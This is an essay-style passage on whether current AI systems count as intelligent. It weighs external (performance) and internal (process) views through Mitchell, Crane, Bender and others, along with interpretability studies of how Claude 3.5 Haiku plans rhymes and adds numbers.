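In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody has it as coherent but remote from most discussion of AI. They then argue that comparisons between people and machines should be fair. People have general intelligence to different degrees and no person is good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine be. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent.

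They are impatient with critics who predict that AI will fail at a task it cannot quite do yet, then choose a new task whenever it succeeds. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

One objection is that the comparison is unfair because our concept of intelligence comes from people, whose minds we don't fully understand, whereas engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting text. But we can know what a network learned to do without knowing how it does it. The Sokoban network, for example, learned to plan although nobody had designed it to.

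The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. If a stranger passes a law exam, we expect that they can also follow an argument over dinner, because in people the two abilities go together. We have no comparable experience of machines. The same exam result may therefore justify different conclusions about a person and a model, even if we define intelligence the same way for both.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defends a functional account of intelligence in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He thinks intelligence is about what something can do, not how it was made or where it came from. In PRINT's *Is Artificial Intelligence Truly Artificial?* he compares AI to synthetic diamonds, which come from a laboratory instead of deep in the Earth but are still real diamonds, not "cubic zirconias or some other bogus article". He adds that we don't test people's intelligence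 by opening up their heads.

The diamond comparison is a good argument against judging a thing by its origin, but not for judging it by what it does. A synthetic diamond is real because its carbon atoms have the same arrangement as those in a natural one. A cubic zirconia can sparkle just as well in a ring but is not a diamond, because it is made of something else. So the comparison fits Block's position better than Agüera y Arcas's. But diamonds may be the wrong comparison for intelligence. If intelligence is more like a bridge, which is anything that reliably carries you across, then the functional account is right.

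His remark about opening heads is true of ordinary tests. But it concerns evidence, and doctors did start examining patients' brain activity when they needed to know whether someone who couldn't respond had understood them.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most influential attempt to turn the external view into a working standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its first principle is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system can qualify without being conscious or thinking or understanding as humans do. The paper grades systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The chess computer Deep Blue is rated a narrow virtuoso.

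Another principle in "Levels of AGI" is to focus on potential, not deployment. A model that could do an accountant's job qualifies even if no firm uses it. Judging systems by their capacities avoids the odd results of judging them by their effects, such as a route planner that stops being intelligent when its driver ignores it.

### A clever horse and a broken dishwasher

Mitchell calls AI an alien kind of intelligence because the models learn and reason differently from people. She wants researchers to study them with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either.

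Her cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. If you asked for 14 plus 12, he tapped 26 times. Many scientists believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to read a tiny signal that people unconsciously gave when he reached the right number.

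Mitchell describes a similar case in AI. A system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer them, because something in the questions' wording revealed the answers.

Mitchell borrows from psychology the distinction between competence and performance. A student who knows the material but freezes in an exam has competence without performance. Another may have memorized a solution from the textbook without understanding it, and be lost when the teacher changes the problem slightly. Mitchell says that language models can write a lovely, coherent short story and then often fail in weird ways when you ask them questions about it.

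These are good reasons to distrust a single benchmark, but they support the internal view less than they may seem to. Pfungst studied only Hans's behaviour, changing the situation and watching how the horse responded. The teacher discovers the memorized solution by setting another problem. In each case, a small sample of behaviour had misled people about how the horse or student would behave in other situations, and observing more behaviour corrected the mistake. Someone who defines intelligence by performance across all situations can therefore accept all of Mitchell's examples.

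*А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of interviews by the magazine *Undark*, reports another of Mitchell's examples. Your dishwasher breaks, and ChatGPT advises you to press the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person looking at the machine would probably work out which one was meant, while a model that can write the instructions might be unable to follow them. Mitchell doubts that we can separate reasoning from acting in the physical world as easily as researchers assume. This is a reason to rate the models lower, but again an external one.

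*Undark* interviewed five experts in September 2026, and their views didn't divide neatly into two camps. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist, defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings. She thinks machines already have it, and one of her examples is a system she helped create that forecasts the weather tens of thousands of times faster than conventional methods. Brock could find no easy way to exclude a weather program, which looked like a problem for Brock's account, but Anandkumar is happy to count hers as intelligent.

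The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that intelligence is a single ability. People use different skills for different tasks, and these skills can interfere with each other. A toddler who spends an hour dropping things to see what happens is exploring, and would learn less if she were trying to get a particular result as fast as possible. If Gopnik is right, a system could be excellent at reaching goals and poor at exploring, and asking how intelligent it is overall would be pointless.

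### Meaning and points of view

Some well-known arguments against language models are about whether the models understand anything, have minds, or are conscious. A person can accept one of these arguments and still think the models are intelligent in the sense used in the last few paragraphs.

The linguist Emily Bender, the most sceptical of the experts in Antipov's summary, argues that skill with words doesn't show a grasp of their meaning. When we read fluent text, including ChatGPT's output, we automatically assume that somebody's thoughts lie behind it, and we fill in the meaning from our own knowledge and experience. This explains very well why people confided in ELIZA, but it explains less about the Riemann proof, because Lean doesn't fill in anything and rejects an argument if a step is missing.

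Bender could reply that Lean checks only whether symbols follow from other symbols, and that whoever produced them needn't know what a prime number is. If so, meaning isn't necessary for solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and a person who cares about problem-solving may stop asking about it. Downes (2026), in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, complains that the *Undark* experts mostly say that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different without explaining why. He asks how humans attach meaning to words.

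Mitchell is more cautious about the word "understanding". A philosopher who visited her institute distinguished 25 types of understanding, and Mitchell isn't sure that any of them is the real one. She suspects that models understand things along some dimensions but not others.

The philosopher Tim Crane argues from the way these systems are built. In Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the interviewer sets out Crane's reasoning and Crane accepts the summary:

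1. To have a mind, a thing must have a point of view, perhaps a single, unified one.
2. At any moment, hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting the same underlying model, which answers them from all sorts of perspectives.
3. If one person produced all that text, we would think they had suffered some kind of breakdown.
4. So the model has no single point of view, and therefore no mind.

The third step is the weak one because it treats the model and all its conversations as one candidate for a mind. Suppose we copied somebody's brain a thousand times and the copies formed different opinions. We would say there were now a thousand people who disagreed, not that none of them had a point of view. A defender of AI minds could likewise say that each conversation is a separate candidate. Crane might answer that something that lasts only as long as a conversation is too insubstantial to have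 a point of view, but that would be a different argument.

Crane's view of intelligence is separate from this conclusion about minds, and more surprising. He thinks that "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "rational" or "moral". We can think intelligently or unintelligently, as Ryle said of theorizing, and either way we are thinking. Intelligence therefore has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and there is no single scale of it running from bacteria to famous philosophers. People who equate intelligence with IQ scores have merely stipulated a narrow meaning for the word.

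If Crane is right, Legg and Hutter's formula is also a stipulation, as its dependence on a reference machine suggests. But we can often compare things without a single scale. There is no fact about whether a great sprinter is a better athlete than a great swimmer, though both are better athletes than someone who can neither run nor swim. Similarly, a model that improved at every cognitive task would be more intelligent than before, however we reasonably weighted the tasks.

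Calling intelligence evaluative also leaves open what we are evaluating. A teacher can give marks for the answer or for the working.

In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that a mental state is something a creature does to achieve a goal, and that a system's goals have to be its own. In his view, a thermostat regulates the temperature but doesn't have the goal of regulating it. He accepts that AI agents invent complicated sub-goals, but thinks these make sense only as part of what a human asked for, much as dodging a defender makes sense only if you are trying to score. Sutton would disagree, since he says the thermostat has a goal whenever an observer does best to think of it that way. Cochrane still calls the agents' recent feats astonishing.

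In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi separate intelligence from consciousness and conclude that AI on silicon chips is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it is. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, quotes their account of intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". By that account, the list machine that Block invented would seem to be intelligent, since it converses as well as anybody. Block may have changed his mind, or the three may have agreed on a loose phrase because their subject was consciousness.

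Fleming, who also studies consciousness, objects that the phrase is far too broad. If every function counts as intelligence, then any ability researchers measure in a machine can only be evidence of intelligence, not of consciousness, however closely it resembles consciousness in humans. Seth, Block and Tononi would then have ruled out conscious AI by definition rather than by experiment. Fleming's objection is fair, and the external view of intelligence invites the same mistake. Someone can believe that intelligence is only performance without believing that it covers everything a mind does.

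### Opening the models

Researchers can study how a model produces its answers without first settling what minds are. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues trace some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models.

The main obstacle is that each number inside a network usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so it is hard to say what any one of them stands for. The researchers dealt with this in three stages:

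1. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model's calculation. It uses "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as rabbits or numbers ending in 9.
2. For one prompt at a time, they worked out which features strengthened or weakened which others, and drew a diagram of the route from the prompt to the answer.
3. They went back to the original model, strengthened or suppressed some of the features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

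In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Although the model writes one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature before the second line, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

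This resembles what Cruz found in chess, where disturbing one line of play made the network more likely to choose another. Here there are two candidate words, and removing one leads the model to use the other. This is good evidence that the model aims at a word in advance, but weaker evidence that it compares the candidates by some criterion, since it might use whichever is more strongly active.

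In another experiment, the model added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these can determine the answer. For example, if the estimate narrows it to somewhere from 88 to 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The last-digit route works much like a small lookup table covering 100 pairs of digits. A table of the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers would need 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. So the model contains something like a list, but uses it as one step in a procedure that covers far more sums than the list does. People use memorized times tables the same way in long multiplication.

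When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to do it. A model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of what happens inside it. Humans aren't much better at explaining their own thinking. Janna Levin, who hosts the *Quanta* programme with Strogatz, remarks that she couldn't tell you how she is constructing the sentence she is speaking.

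The method has serious limits. The readable network captures only part of the model's calculation, and may sometimes reach the right result in a different way than the model does. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Analyzing even a short prompt took hours. The study shows that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

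A later paper, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025), reports that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised on the rhyming task instead of planning ahead. When it wrote code, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar tasks. Someone who saw only a successful couplet could not tell which method had produced it.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku starts new lines in the right place when it continues a text whose lines all have about the same width. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains, compares this with the usual width, and estimates whether the next word will fit. The researchers used their knowledge of this internal computation to predict where the model's behaviour would go wrong, and found strings of symbols that disrupt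 the count.

### The same rabbit, seen from both sides

Someone who judges intelligence by performance can find it interesting that the model planned the rhyme "rabbit" in advance without thinking this settles whether the model is intelligent. A good couplet shows that the model can write couplets, whether it planned the rhyme or improvised. The line-counting study would interest them more, because it predicts the model's mistakes.

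The planned rhyme "rabbit" may matter a great deal on the internal view, but people who hold that view have to say which process intelligence requires. If it requires some looking ahead, Claude 3.5 Haiku showed it in this couplet and Gemma didn't. If it requires the processing that humans use, the two-route addition counts against the model because schools don't teach addition that way, though nobody has traced a person's addition in the same detail. Block's original argument excluded only very simple processing that relies on an enormous memory. A network that plans a rhyme and combines two kinds of arithmetic isn't like that, so someone who accepts that argument could study these diagrams and conclude that language models may well be intelligent.

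People who hold either the internal or the external view can therefore be sceptical or enthusiastic about AI. The dishwasher example shows this for the external view.

Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, argue that definitions of AI differ more because of philosophical assumptions than because of disagreement over evidence. That seems true of only some participants in the dispute over language models.

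Mitchell could clearly change her mind. In about 2021 she told Strogatz that machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to anything they hadn't trained on. When he reminded her of this in 2026, she said that it had become hard to know what transfer means for a model "trained on everything". The difficulty is real, because a test of transfer needs a problem unlike anything in the training data, and outsiders don't know what is in the data, though Chen and colleagues might see her answer as another retreat. Claude didn't copy the Riemann proof, since there was no answer to copy, but the proof doesn't show that Claude's skill extends beyond mathematics. Mitchell had asked whether success in mathematics would spread to other fields or stay where it was, like Deep Blue's in chess. She also hopes that research inside the models will show what mistakes they are likely to make, so good results from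 that research should influence her opinion too.

Chen and colleagues rely on what the models can do, so they should change their minds if those abilities turned out to be like Clever Hans's and vanished when the questions changed slightly, or if the answers were secretly coming from somewhere else. A discovery only about how the models produce their answers shouldn't change their minds. If it would, they hold a version of the internal view.

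Better scores wouldn't persuade Crane that there is a scale of intelligence. He might accept that a system had a mind if it had one continuous perspective, remembered its conversations and stood by what it said in them, since his argument depends on language models lacking such a perspective. Cochrane would want to see a system that cared about something in its own right, which he thinks requires being alive.

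In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas complains that the most extreme critics won't accept a model as intelligent no matter what it does. That isn't unreasonable in itself, since a jeweller shouldn't accept a zirconia as a diamond however much it sparkles. But the jeweller can say which arrangement of atoms would persuade her, and she has an instrument that detects it. Critics who think that models lack meaning should likewise say what they would need to find inside one, and how we know that people have it.
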